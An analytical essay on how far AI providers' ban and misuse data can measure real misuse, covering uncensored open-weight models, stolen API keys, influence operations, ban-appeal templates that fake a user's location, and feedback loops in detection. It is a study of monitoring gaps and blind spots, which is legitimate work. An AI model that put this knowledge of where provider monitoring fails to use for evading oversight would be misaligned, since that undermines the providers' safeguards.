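Missing accounts matter less for claims that something is possible, since one good example is enough. GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company reported in November 2025. The group received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors used. This proves that an actor can be extremely dangerous without using an unusual number of techniques, whoever else is missing from the data. One example can't show how common such actors are.

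### People who run their own models

Some actors can't be detected by any provider because they use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the use. These models are often called uncensored if someone has removed their safeguards or they never had any.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to count the uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Testing every model would have taken too long, so they mapped how 17,104 of them were related through shared training data and parent models. Starting from 1,218 models known to be uncensored, they used the map to identify 11,598. They then tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored.

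Twenty-five of the models had been downloaded more than a million times each, and the most popular one more than 19 million times. That one is a general-purpose model with no built-in moderation, so most of its downloads probably had nothing to do with crime. About three quarters of the 11,598 models were compressed versions of other models, made to run on cheaper hardware. The figures show that people who want an uncensored model can easily get one, but they are a poor guide to how many offenders do.

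Lin and colleagues came closer to measuring actual use by looking for services built on these models. They found 52 websites, including 37 that offered sexual role-play and 10 that offered help with hacking or malicious code. They also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Some of those 32 listings advertised services, and in others experienced users advised newcomers on alternatives to paid criminal tools.

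This is good evidence that some criminals work where no provider can see them, but 32 listings could come from a few dozen people or from a large group that rarely advertises. The findings also suggest that the mix of misuse is different outside the big providers. Of the models whose developers described a purpose, 3,446 were meant for sexual role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Applying the proportions in a provider's ban data to all AI misuse would probably underestimate the share of sexual content.

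About 71% of the 52 websites let customers choose censored or closed models as well as uncensored ones. Some of those customers' activity may therefore reach a commercial provider, which will attribute it to the website.

The study is also old for this field, since it describes the models available around 2024. Open-weight models have since become much more useful to attackers. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported in 2026 on an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, performed competitively with the leading closed models of the time on structured cybersecurity tasks, although it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. When open-weight models were much weaker, attackers had a stronger reason to use a provider that might catch them. As the gap narrows, more attackers can do without a provider, and the provider's data may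 cover a shrinking share of misuse.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described such a shift in November 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the agency had seen a rise in AI-driven attacks across several sectors since September. The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

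This evidence is valuable because it comes from the victims' side, where an organisation can notice an attack whether or not the attacker had an account with Anthropic or OpenAI. However, the NCSC gave no counts and did not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access. The distinction matters because a provider can have records of resold access, which still passes through somebody's account, but not of an open model running on a private computer.

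The NCSC's evidence also has a selection problem. Martin reports that the current hacking software is noisy and therefore easy to detect, and that the agency warns this may change. Victims are more likely to notice a noisy attack than a quiet one, so quiet attackers may be missing from both the provider's records and the NCSC's.

ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that, in an older assessment, the NCSC expected only "highly capable state actors" to have the resources to build their own offensive AI models by 2027. The agency expected the rest, who are the majority, to use existing models. If that is right, the actors with private models are few but unusually important, and a provider would learn nothing from its own accounts about what they do with those models.

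### Actors a provider sees only in part

Like the French-speaking hacktivist with stolen API keys, some other attackers described by Anthropic worked through someone else's account. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole a victim's AI access keys during their intrusions and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic eventually found the activity, but nobody knows how many similar cases remain hidden in ordinary customers' accounts.

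Other actors do part of their work with one provider's model and the rest elsewhere. In OpenAI's August 2026 case about the fake think tank, for example, the company found that its models had not produced the website's content, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. Some of that content looked like machine-translated writing by a Slavic-language speaker. The operators had used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the site, so a dataset built only from the accounts' requests would have described the operation as a small social media campaign.

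A larger case followed in October, when OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. One of the two operations it describes came from Russia and targeted Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators used an invented person to control an organisation called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre hired people in the region who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was research by the people it hired.

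The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material, although they produced some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. If an analyst classified the accounts by what people asked the model to do, office work might be the largest category.

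Yet OpenAI rated this the most serious influence operation it had disrupted, and the first to reach Category 5 on the six-point scale it uses to measure how far an operation's content spreads. How much the model helped the operators was a poor guide to how important the operation was.

Detection can also depend on small habits. In this case, the operators used ChatGPT when writing internal reports to their boss, which gave OpenAI an account of work done almost entirely outside ChatGPT. Without those reports, OpenAI would have had much less to find. In *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, Huo (2026) notes that they described campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. CyberScoop reported an earlier case, from June 2026, in which operators used ChatGPT to edit work reports about their social media campaigns. Such reports need careful reading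 because the people writing them want to impress their superiors. OpenAI found that the Russian operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Bot Mutiny reports the company's view that, among these, operations that get their content into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. This is plausible, and the October cases fit it. In the second operation, from Iran, almost 100 articles published under seven false names were rated Category 4, while the same operators' social media comments reached only Category 2. But an operation that relies on hired researchers and friendly editors may have little use for ChatGPT, so OpenAI is probably less likely to find it than one that produces thousands of posts. Such operations could therefore make up a much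 smaller share of the 30 than of influence operations overall.

Researchers raised a similar concern when OpenAI began publishing these reports. In 2024 the influence operations it had found looked simplistic and ineffective, but Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* that people should not "over-index" on the company's latest report. The Category 5 case, about two years later, may reflect a real change in what such groups do, or OpenAI may have found a kind of operation that had existed all along.

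### The skilled groups that were caught

Banned-account data includes skilled attackers as well as careless amateurs. Anthropic caught a Russian espionage group that it calls GTG-20006, and its attribution fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, one of the best-known Russian hacking groups. The group used AI at every stage of its operations, including moving through victims' networks and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. GTG-1002 also used Claude to break into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries before Anthropic stopped it.

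These cases rule out the strongest version of the worry, that capable state groups never use monitored models or are never caught when they do. The groups had an obvious reason to risk being caught, because the best closed models are better than anything they could download. The cases also suggest that investigators will work hard to find such groups, which raises the ratio of inclusion probabilities.

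The two cases don't show Anthropic's recall, meaning the share of such groups on its platform that it caught. Recall would be 67% if Anthropic had caught two out of three groups and 5% if it had caught two out of 40, but the published reports would look the same. Both groups had already broken into important targets by the time Anthropic acted, so a group with more limited aims might have finished and left before it was caught.

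It is also getting harder to say which missing actors count as skilled. Anthropic writes that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because individuals can now run campaigns that used to require a well-resourced team. An analyst who wants to estimate recall separately for state groups and amateurs can therefore no longer rely on the quality of an attack to tell them apart.

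## Telling a rise in misuse from a change in detection

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. One possible reason for this nearly eightfold rise is that many more people were misusing Claude. But the number of bans depends on four quantities:

bans = accounts × violation rate × detection rate + false positives

The violation rate is the share of accounts that break the provider's rules, and the detection rate is the share of rule-breaking accounts that the provider bans. In the invented example below, four changes each double the number of bans.

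| Situation | Accounts | Violation rate | Detection rate | False positives | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 2% | 40% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Twice as many users | 2,000,000 | 2% | 40% | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| More rule-breaking | 1,000,000 | 4.5% | 40% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Better detection | 1,000,000 | 2% | 90% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| More mistakes | 1,000,000 | 2% | 40% | 12,000 | 20,000 |

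Users became more likely to break the rules in only one of these cases. But the violation rate can rise even when behavior stays the same, if a provider adds a rule against something that some of its customers already do.

### Four half-years of bans

Anthropic has published figures for four half-years. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
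|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

The total fell by 37% between the first two periods. Few people would conclude that misuse of Claude fell that much in early 2025, and Anthropic's reports of child abuse material rose from 421 pieces of content to 613. Anyone who treats the later jump in the total as a measure of misuse needs a reason to interpret the earlier fall differently.

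The list of rules that Anthropic names with its figures has also grown. Anthropic named only the usage policy with its figures for late 2024 and early 2025. It added the terms of service and the rules on supported regions to the list in January 2026, when it published the figures for late 2025.

Bans doubled, from 690,000 to 1.45 million, when Anthropic adopted this wider description. The description can't explain the much larger jump that followed, because Anthropic used the same wording for the first half of 2026. The new wording may not reflect a change in what the company counted. Users in mainland China, where Claude is not available, were already sharing advice on appealing bans in August 2024, and the earliest total may include some of those bans.

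### What appeals reveal about mistakes

Successful appeals grew 25-fold between the last two periods, three times as fast as bans. The simplest explanation is that a larger share of Anthropic's bans were mistakes. But the success rate also depends on who appeals, how well they argue and how generous the reviewers are.

A successful appeal doesn't prove that the ban was wrong. *Claude封号简史* (2026), a history of Claude bans on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an August 2024 template for appeal letters from the Chinese forum LINUX DO. In the template, the user poses as an American who needed a proxy while in China on business. One user reported recovering an old account with it. If more people learned to write such letters, the success rate of appeals could rise without any increase in mistaken bans.

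It can also be unclear whether a ban counts as a mistake. 凤凰网 describes a user in mainland China who had taken care for more than a year to avoid being banned for living there. Anthropic then closed the account because its systems judged the user to be under 18. If the user was an adult, the stated reason was wrong, but the account had been breaking the rule on supported regions all along.

The appeal figures are more useful for setting a rough limit on mistaken bans. Suppose that all 398,000 appeals came from innocent users, and that only one in ten innocent users appealed. Both assumptions are invented, and the first is deliberately extreme. They would imply about 4 million mistaken bans, or 40% of the 9.95 million increase. Mistakes could explain most of the increase only if innocent users hardly ever appealed.

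### Possible causes of the jump

Anthropic's page does not explain the rise to 11.4 million bans. User growth must account for some of it. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew 14-fold while bans grew 16.5-fold over the same year, so bans per dollar of revenue rose by only about 18%.

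Revenue is a poor substitute for the number of accounts, however. A business can spend ten times as much on Claude without opening another account, and free accounts bring in no revenue. Accounts probably grew more slowly than revenue, which would leave more of the rise in bans unexplained.

Rule changes seem a weaker explanation. The usage policy took effect on 15 September 2025, according to ConductAtlas, so it applied for more than half of the period from July to December 2025. If the policy had immediately raised bans from the rate of early 2025 to the rate of early 2026, the total for those six months would have been about 7 million, but it was 1.45 million. A new rule can still have a delayed effect if the provider takes months to build the systems that enforce it.

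Mass-produced accounts could add bans much faster. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Even if all those bans fell in the first half of 2026, they would be only 0.2% of the total. But networks that resell access replace the accounts they lose. If Anthropic closed all 20,000 of a network's accounts every week and the network replaced them each time, it would add 520,000 bans in half a year. Twenty such networks would be enough to explain the whole increase.

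If Anthropic closed the accounts once a month instead, it would record less than a quarter as many bans. Faster detection also leads the networks to open more accounts, so the quantities in the formula are not independent.

The appeal rate is some evidence against this explanation. People who run disposable accounts have little reason to appeal, so a surge in such accounts should have lowered the number of appeals per 100 bans, but it only fell from 3.6 to 3.5. The rate may have held steady because resellers appealed in bulk using templates, or because Anthropic banned many more ordinary users at the same time.

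There is good evidence that detection changed. By February 2026, Anthropic had built several classifiers to recognise attempts to copy Claude and tools to find coordinated activity across many accounts. It had also tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters often exploited. In March, the company added a hidden check to Claude Code to catch unauthorised resellers. The Decoder reported that an employee later called this an experiment and said the team had since released stronger protections. In April, according to Business Today (2026), Anthropic began requesting identity documents from some users whose activity looked fraudulent or abusive.

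Verification can raise or lower the number of bans. It exposes some existing accounts, but it also stops people from opening accounts that Anthropic would later have banned. Effective verification could therefore reduce both misuse and bans, while verification that is easy to get around could increase bans.

Anthropic has confirmed that there were mass-produced accounts and new detection systems, but has not said how many of the 11.4 million bans resulted from them. The rise in bans most likely came from user growth combined with much more automated enforcement, especially against resellers and people in unsupported countries. The evidence can be explained without an eightfold rise in the share of users who commit fraud or write malware.

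The total for the second half of 2026 will be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic expanded its systems for finding and restricting violators in August and September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which describes the company's filing for its stock market listing. Customers who broke the rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic expects that share to shrink, but warns that the estimate may change as better monitoring uncovers activity it had missed. Bans could therefore rise while violators' share of revenue falls.

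### The rise in risky actors from 33% to 56%

In the 832-account study, Guru and colleagues found that 33.5% of actors had a medium or higher risk score in the first six months and 56.1% in the second. This is the study's best-known trend, and because it is a change in a percentage, growth in the number of users cannot produce it directly. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If each half of the year had about 416 accounts, random variation would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 percentage points, far less than the 22.6-point gap in the study.

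The odds of a medium or higher score rose from 0.50 to 1.28, a factor of 2.5. By the odds rule, the same rise would appear if nobody's behaviour changed but riskier accounts' likelihood of entering the dataset, relative to other accounts, rose by the same factor.

In an invented example, there are 10,000 malicious cyber accounts in each half of the year, and 3,350 of them are riskier. In the first half, 4% of the riskier accounts and 4% of the others enter the dataset, so 134 of its 400 accounts, or 33.5%, are riskier. In the second half, just over 10% of the riskier accounts enter the dataset, but still only 4% of the others, so 340 of its 606 accounts, or 56.1%, are riskier.

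Such a change is easy to imagine when a provider initially catches few of the riskier accounts. If it already caught more than about 40% of them, their probability of inclusion could not rise 2.5-fold, because it would exceed 100%. Selection could then explain the whole increase only if lower-risk accounts also became less likely to enter the dataset.

Selection may explain only part of the rise. The next table shows what the true share in the second half would be under different changes in selection, if the 33.5% for the first half was correct.

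| Change in the relative chance of including riskier accounts | True share in the second half |
|---|---|
| No change | 56.1% |
| 1.5 times | 46.0% |
| 2 times | 39.0% |
| 2.5 times | 33.8% |
| 3 times | 29.9% |

With a threefold change in selection, the true share would have fallen while the published share rose.

The score itself could also have changed, since it relies partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers. If the company added classifiers during the year, the same behaviour might have set off more of them and scored higher. Even a small shift in scores can move many accounts across a threshold. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about 6 points would raise the share from 33.5% to 56.1%. The bell curve and its standard deviation are hypothetical, but for comparison, accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 10.5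 points higher on average than those that did not.

Guru and colleagues grant that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but they believe part of it is real. More actors asked for help with work inside a network they had already entered, and this kind of work used to be largely confined to a small high-risk group. Between the two halves of the year, requests to list the accounts on a system rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while development of tools such as malware fell by 12% and phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues also saw more actors with low or moderate skill using Claude in live operations.

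These changes fit a real shift towards more dangerous work, but they are not independent evidence of one, because the techniques come from the same 832 accounts as the risk scores. If Anthropic became better at finding attackers who operate inside victims' networks, both the scores and the techniques would move in the direction the study found.

Other results from the study make the rise harder to explain. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, which is some evidence that records did not simply become more detailed, because more detailed records should contain more techniques. But the balance between early-stage and late-stage attack techniques also remained stable, and the late-stage share should have grown noticeably if actors had moved strongly towards live operations.

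Guru and colleagues offer a possible way to reconcile these results. They argue that the most dangerous actors differ from others in how they use AI agents to link techniques, which a count of techniques doesn't measure. An actor could therefore become much more dangerous while using the same techniques. But a change in the classifiers would also raise scores without changing the techniques, so the stable mix of techniques fits both explanations.

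Later cases make a real increase more plausible. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that the automated method it documented in November 2025 has spread to every class of actor it investigated. Publicly available software such as PentAGI now gives anyone much of the same automation. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work when a criminal copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how much more common such operations became between the two halves of the study.

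Some of the rise from 33.5% to 56.1% is probably real, because better tools became available to many more people during the year. The published data can't show whether the real increase was 2 percentage points or 20.

### Checks that a provider could run

The most direct check is to run the same version of a detector on activity from both periods. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, either fine-tuned or given special instructions, so the company would have to preserve the model, its instructions and the score at which it flags an account.

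Suppose that the old version finds 1,000 violating accounts in the first period and 1,200 in the second, while a new version finds 3,000 in the second. These are invented numbers, with false positives already removed. Recorded cases have tripled, and the increase splits into two parts:

3 = 1.2 × 2.5

The factor of 1.2 is the growth measured with the same detector, and the factor of 2.5 is the effect of replacing that detector. Dividing 1.2 by the factor by which the number of accounts grew would show whether violations had become more common per account.

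The detector has to run on all the activity that the provider still holds, or on a random sample of it, because running it only on banned accounts would not solve the selection problem. Rescoring the 832 accounts with one version of the risk score would still be useful. If the share still rose from about a third to more than half, changes in scoring could not explain the rise, but changes in how the accounts were selected still could.

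A frozen detector can become less effective as offenders learn to avoid it. In the example, it might miss a larger share of violating accounts in the second period than in the first, and 1.2 would then be too low. A provider could test for this by having people review a random sample of accounts from each period and checking what share of the violations the frozen detector found. Detectors retrained on past bans have a separate problem, because each version depends partly on what earlier ones found.

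Another check is to look at a detection channel that stayed the same. Anthropic's child-safety figures nearly allow this. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic described only hash matching and reported 613 pieces of content. By the second half, it had added classifiers, and it reported 5,005 pieces. For the first half of 2026, it gave a total of 15,079 reports, 12,614 of them from hash matching.

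Counts from hash matching alone rose about 21-fold in a year, so the new classifiers explain only a small part of the total increase. The totals alone would not show this. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure counts pieces of content and the later one counts reports. Anthropic could also have expanded its list of known images or checked uploads in more places. It would have to publish the dates of any such changes to show that its use of hash matching stayed constant.

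Dates would also help in interpreting the ban totals. The new classifiers, the Claude Code check and the identity checks all arrived before the end of June 2026, so half-yearly figures can't separate their effects. With weekly figures, a sudden rise in the week one of these launched would suggest a change in detection. A steady climb that began earlier would fit growth in users or misuse better, although a classifier that Anthropic introduced gradually could produce the same pattern.

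Comparing accounts of the same type can rule out changes in the mix of users. Account age would be especially informative for the ban totals. Resellers replacing banned accounts would be a likely cause of the growth if most of it came from accounts less than a day old, but a much less likely one if it came from paying customers who had been active for months.

Guru and colleagues found no statistically distinguishable difference in risk between actors who used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding tools. If that held in both halves of the year, a shift from chat to Claude Code would explain little of the change in the share of actors scored at medium risk or higher. Anthropic could check this by publishing that share for each product in each half of the year.

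## Checking for feedback between detection rules and data

When investigators ban an account for phishing, they create a labelled example of phishing. Engineers can use such examples to train classifiers, and analysts can use them to decide which leads to follow. Both will then tend to find more accounts like the ones already banned, which become the next set of examples. In this feedback loop, past detections determine where the provider looks next, so new data seem to confirm the earlier choice. The provider's own earlier data may therefore cause a change in detection that distorts a trend.

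Anthropic's study of 832 accounts describes much of this cycle. Guru and colleagues found that some techniques, such as stealing passwords stored on a computer, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors as among actors in general. Anthropic then expanded its classifiers and probes, another type of automated detector, to catch techniques associated with high risk scores. Its next dataset will probably contain more accounts that use those techniques, even if attackers use them no more often than before.

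Detection hits count toward the risk scores, so a new classifier for password theft would make that technique look more dangerous, and the higher score would then seem to justify the classifier.

Anthropic should use what it learns from its bans. It is also developing ways to detect behaviour that the ATT&CK catalogue doesn't cover, such as AI agents that carry out many steps of an attack on their own, and these methods may catch accounts unlike the ones it already knows. The feedback loop becomes a problem when someone uses the resulting bans to measure misuse.

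### One officer and two neighbourhoods

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) studies the same cycle in software that uses crime records to decide where police patrol. In its model, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, and visits one each day. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crimes recorded so far. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching neighbourhood. Another ball of that colour goes into the urn only if the officer finds a crime there.

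The aim is for each neighbourhood to get the same share of visits as it has of crime. The model makes this easier than it would be in reality, because the officer always finds crime at the true local rate. Let a and b be the numbers of red and black balls, and let λA and λB be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to A and to B. Then

chance that the next ball added is red = (a × λA) ÷ (a × λA + b × λB)

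If the two rates are equal, they cancel, which leaves a ÷ (a + b), the share of red balls already in the urn. On average, the urn keeps its starting split. In any single run, the share drifts at first and then settles at a random value, whose distribution depends only on the starting numbers. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100% red. One that starts with 60 red and 40 black will usually settle between 50% and 70%. The officer never learns that the neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, however long the process runs.

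If the crime rates differ, the officer eventually visits only the neighbourhood with more crime. With rates of 10% and 11%, that neighbourhood has just 52% of the crime.

Police records include both crimes that officers find on patrol, which Ensign and colleagues call discovered incidents, and crimes that residents report, which they call reported incidents. Residents can report a crime wherever officers happen to be, so including reports brings the urn model's split of police closer to the true split of crime, but doesn't fully correct it. Ensign and colleagues tested this with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, comparing the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents. The first area should have received 56.7% of the police. It received 100% when the model used only discovered incidents. Their formula gives about 60% if discovered and reported incidents have equal weight.

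That result relies on residents reporting crime at the true rate in both areas. Oakland's initial records were also far from accurate in some places. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609 and a randomly chosen area had 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first.

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball, and adds a new ball only if the second one is of the other colour. Suppose that 90% of the balls are red. The officer then goes to A on 90% of days but discards 90% of the crimes found there, and goes to B on 10% of days but discards only 10%:

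chance of adding a red ball = 0.9 × λA × 0.1

chance of adding a black ball = 0.1 × λB × 0.9

Both chances include the factor 0.9 × 0.1, so new balls are added in the ratio λA to λB and the urn moves towards the true split. Weighting each discovered incident by the inverse of the chance of a visit has the same effect without discarding any data. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Ensign and colleagues apply the discarding step only to discovered incidents, because reported ones don't depend on where the officer went.

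They also tried the correction on PredPol, a commercial system, by filtering the crime records it received. Its predictions then fluctuated around the right split but remained noisy. The correction may fail if patrols are better at finding crime in one area than in another, because the model assumes they find it at the true rate everywhere.

### What happened in Oakland and Los Angeles

Lum and Isaac produced the Oakland estimates in *To predict and serve?* (2016) by combining a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population that matched the city's residents. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two areas, both largely non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. They ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of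 white residents.

An algorithm that copies skewed records will make skewed predictions even without a feedback loop. Lum and Isaac simulated feedback by having police find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them and adding those crimes to the data for later predictions. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the targeted places. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum argues that this would happen even if the records were representative at the start. The 20% was an assumption, and no officer acted on these predictions.

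Los Angeles police officers in three divisions used PredPol's algorithm in a randomised trial. Each day, they received maps of 20 target areas, randomly assigned to come from either the algorithm or a human analyst, and they didn't know which. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of the people arrested. The algorithm's target areas had about twice as many arrests as the analysts', but they also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the algorithm's areas in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%. The Markup (2021) points out that the research came from PredPol's founders.

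The trial is good evidence that using the algorithm instead of an analyst did not make arrests more biased, but it is weaker evidence against feedback. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) notes that the trial did not examine where police end up after long use of the system. The analysts also probably relied on many of the same crime records as the algorithm, so a feedback loop that affected both would not have shown up as a difference between them.

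The risk of a feedback loop also depends on the type of crime. The Los Angeles system predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves, so extra patrols add few records. According to *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), police have more discretion over victimless offences such as drug crime, which makes a loop more likely. Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or discretionary offences.

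Much AI misuse resembles drug crime in that victims rarely report it. When someone asks a model to write malware, for example, there is usually no victim yet, so the record depends on the provider's own detection. Fraud is closer to burglary, because targets may complain to the company whose app the scammers used. A feedback loop is therefore likely to distort malware figures more than fraud figures. But victims' reports can be skewed too. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which districts that reported a smaller share of their crime received fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their true crime rate.

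Replacing software with human judgement or simpler rules doesn't necessarily remove the feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found a similar loop in ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to the places with the most recorded crime. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions the bias led to more policing of White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier studies had found.

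### A provider with 100 reviews a month

This example applies the urn model to a provider, using invented numbers. Each month, classifiers flag 1,000 accounts for possible phishing and 1,000 for possible malware. Staff have time to review 100 of the 2,000, and they divide the reviews in proportion to past finds. So far they have found 60 phishing accounts and 40 malware accounts, so phishing gets 60 reviews and malware gets 40. Staff choose accounts at random within each group.

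Suppose first that 10% of the flagged accounts in each group are malicious. On average, the provider finds six malicious accounts in the 60 phishing reviews and four in the 40 malware reviews. Phishing again makes up 60% of the malicious accounts found, so it gets 60% of the next month's reviews. The true split is 50 to 50, but the expected split stays at 60 to 40 however long the provider continues.

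Now suppose the rates are 12% for phishing and 10% for malware, so the true split is 55 to 45. The table shows how phishing's expected share of the reviews changes, which depends heavily on whether staff count all past finds or only those from the latest month.

| Months | Equal rates | 12% and 10%, counting all past finds | 12% and 10%, counting only the latest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
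| 6 | 60% | 62% | 82% |
| 12 | 60% | 63% | 93% |
| 24 | 60% | 65% | 99% |

Keeping old bans in the data slows the drift because each new month is a small part of the total. A provider has good reason to prefer recent data, since offenders change their methods, but a system that relies only on recent bans can drift much faster.

The repair is to divide the finds in each group by the chance that an account in that group had of being reviewed. For the first month, with rates of 12% and 10%, this gives:

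| | Phishing | Malware |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accounts reviewed | 60 | 40 |
| Chance of review | 6% | 4% |
| Malicious accounts found, on average | 7.2 | 4 |
| Finds ÷ chance of review | 120 | 100 |

The ratio of 120 to 100 matches the true split of about 55 to 45. If both rates had been 10%, the weighted finds would have been 100 and 100. Even if the provider added the weighted finds of 120 and 100 to the original 60 and 40 each month, phishing's share would fall to 54.7% after a year.

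Weighting works poorly if one group gets very few reviews. If malware got only seven reviews, each malware account found would represent about 143 accounts, and reviewers would find no malware accounts in nearly half of all months. After such a month, a provider that counted only the latest month would stop looking for malware. It can avoid this by reserving a minimum number of reviews for each group, perhaps 20 out of 100.

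The weights also correct only for which flagged accounts were reviewed. They can't correct for the absence of accounts that no classifier flagged, because those accounts had no chance of review.

### Learning only from the accounts someone checked

Statisticians use the term "selective-labels problem" for situations where people learn the truth only about the cases they acted on. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lender that wants to test an AI system on its past loans. The lender knows which of its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have. Similarly, a provider knows something about the accounts it investigated and very little about those it left alone.

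This makes a classifier's recall look higher than it is. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the error with a hypothetical cancer scan. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan and 400 a normal one. Doctors biopsy 75 of the patients with abnormal scans and find 50 cancers, then biopsy 40 of those with normal scans and find five. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

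But those patients are not typical of all 500. If the same proportions hold among patients without a biopsy, there are about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones. The scan then detected about 67 of 117 cancers, a recall of only 57%.

The same arithmetic applies to a provider if a classifier replaces the scan and human review replaces the biopsy. A provider that reviews only flagged accounts is in a worse position than these doctors. Every malicious account it confirms is one the classifier flagged, so the classifier's recall appears to be 100%. Testing a new classifier on past bans has a similar flaw, even if engineers kept those bans out of its training data. The test measures how well the classifier finds the kinds of accounts the provider already knew how to find.

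Reviewing some unflagged accounts helps, but a handful is not enough because a single case can change the estimated recall substantially. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 patients with normal scans would raise the estimate from 77% to 87%.

A classifier trained on selective labels can also learn something false. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on heart recordings from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test, to predict which of them would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The researchers then used the models to score untested patients and checked who had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days.

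The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. The three models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but only 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing, among untested ones. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the outcomes were different.

Schubert and colleagues suggest this happens because doctors rarely send a patient with a normal heart recording for an invasive test unless something else, such as the patient's symptoms, worries them. Among tested patients, a normal recording can therefore be associated with disease, even though it isn't among patients in general.

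Something similar could happen with banned accounts. Requests to translate romantic messages, like those of the Cambodian scammers, look harmless on their own. If many bans for this kind of fraud began with outside tips, a classifier trained on them might treat translated love messages as a strong sign of crime. It would perform well on past bans but wrongly flag ordinary couples who speak different languages.

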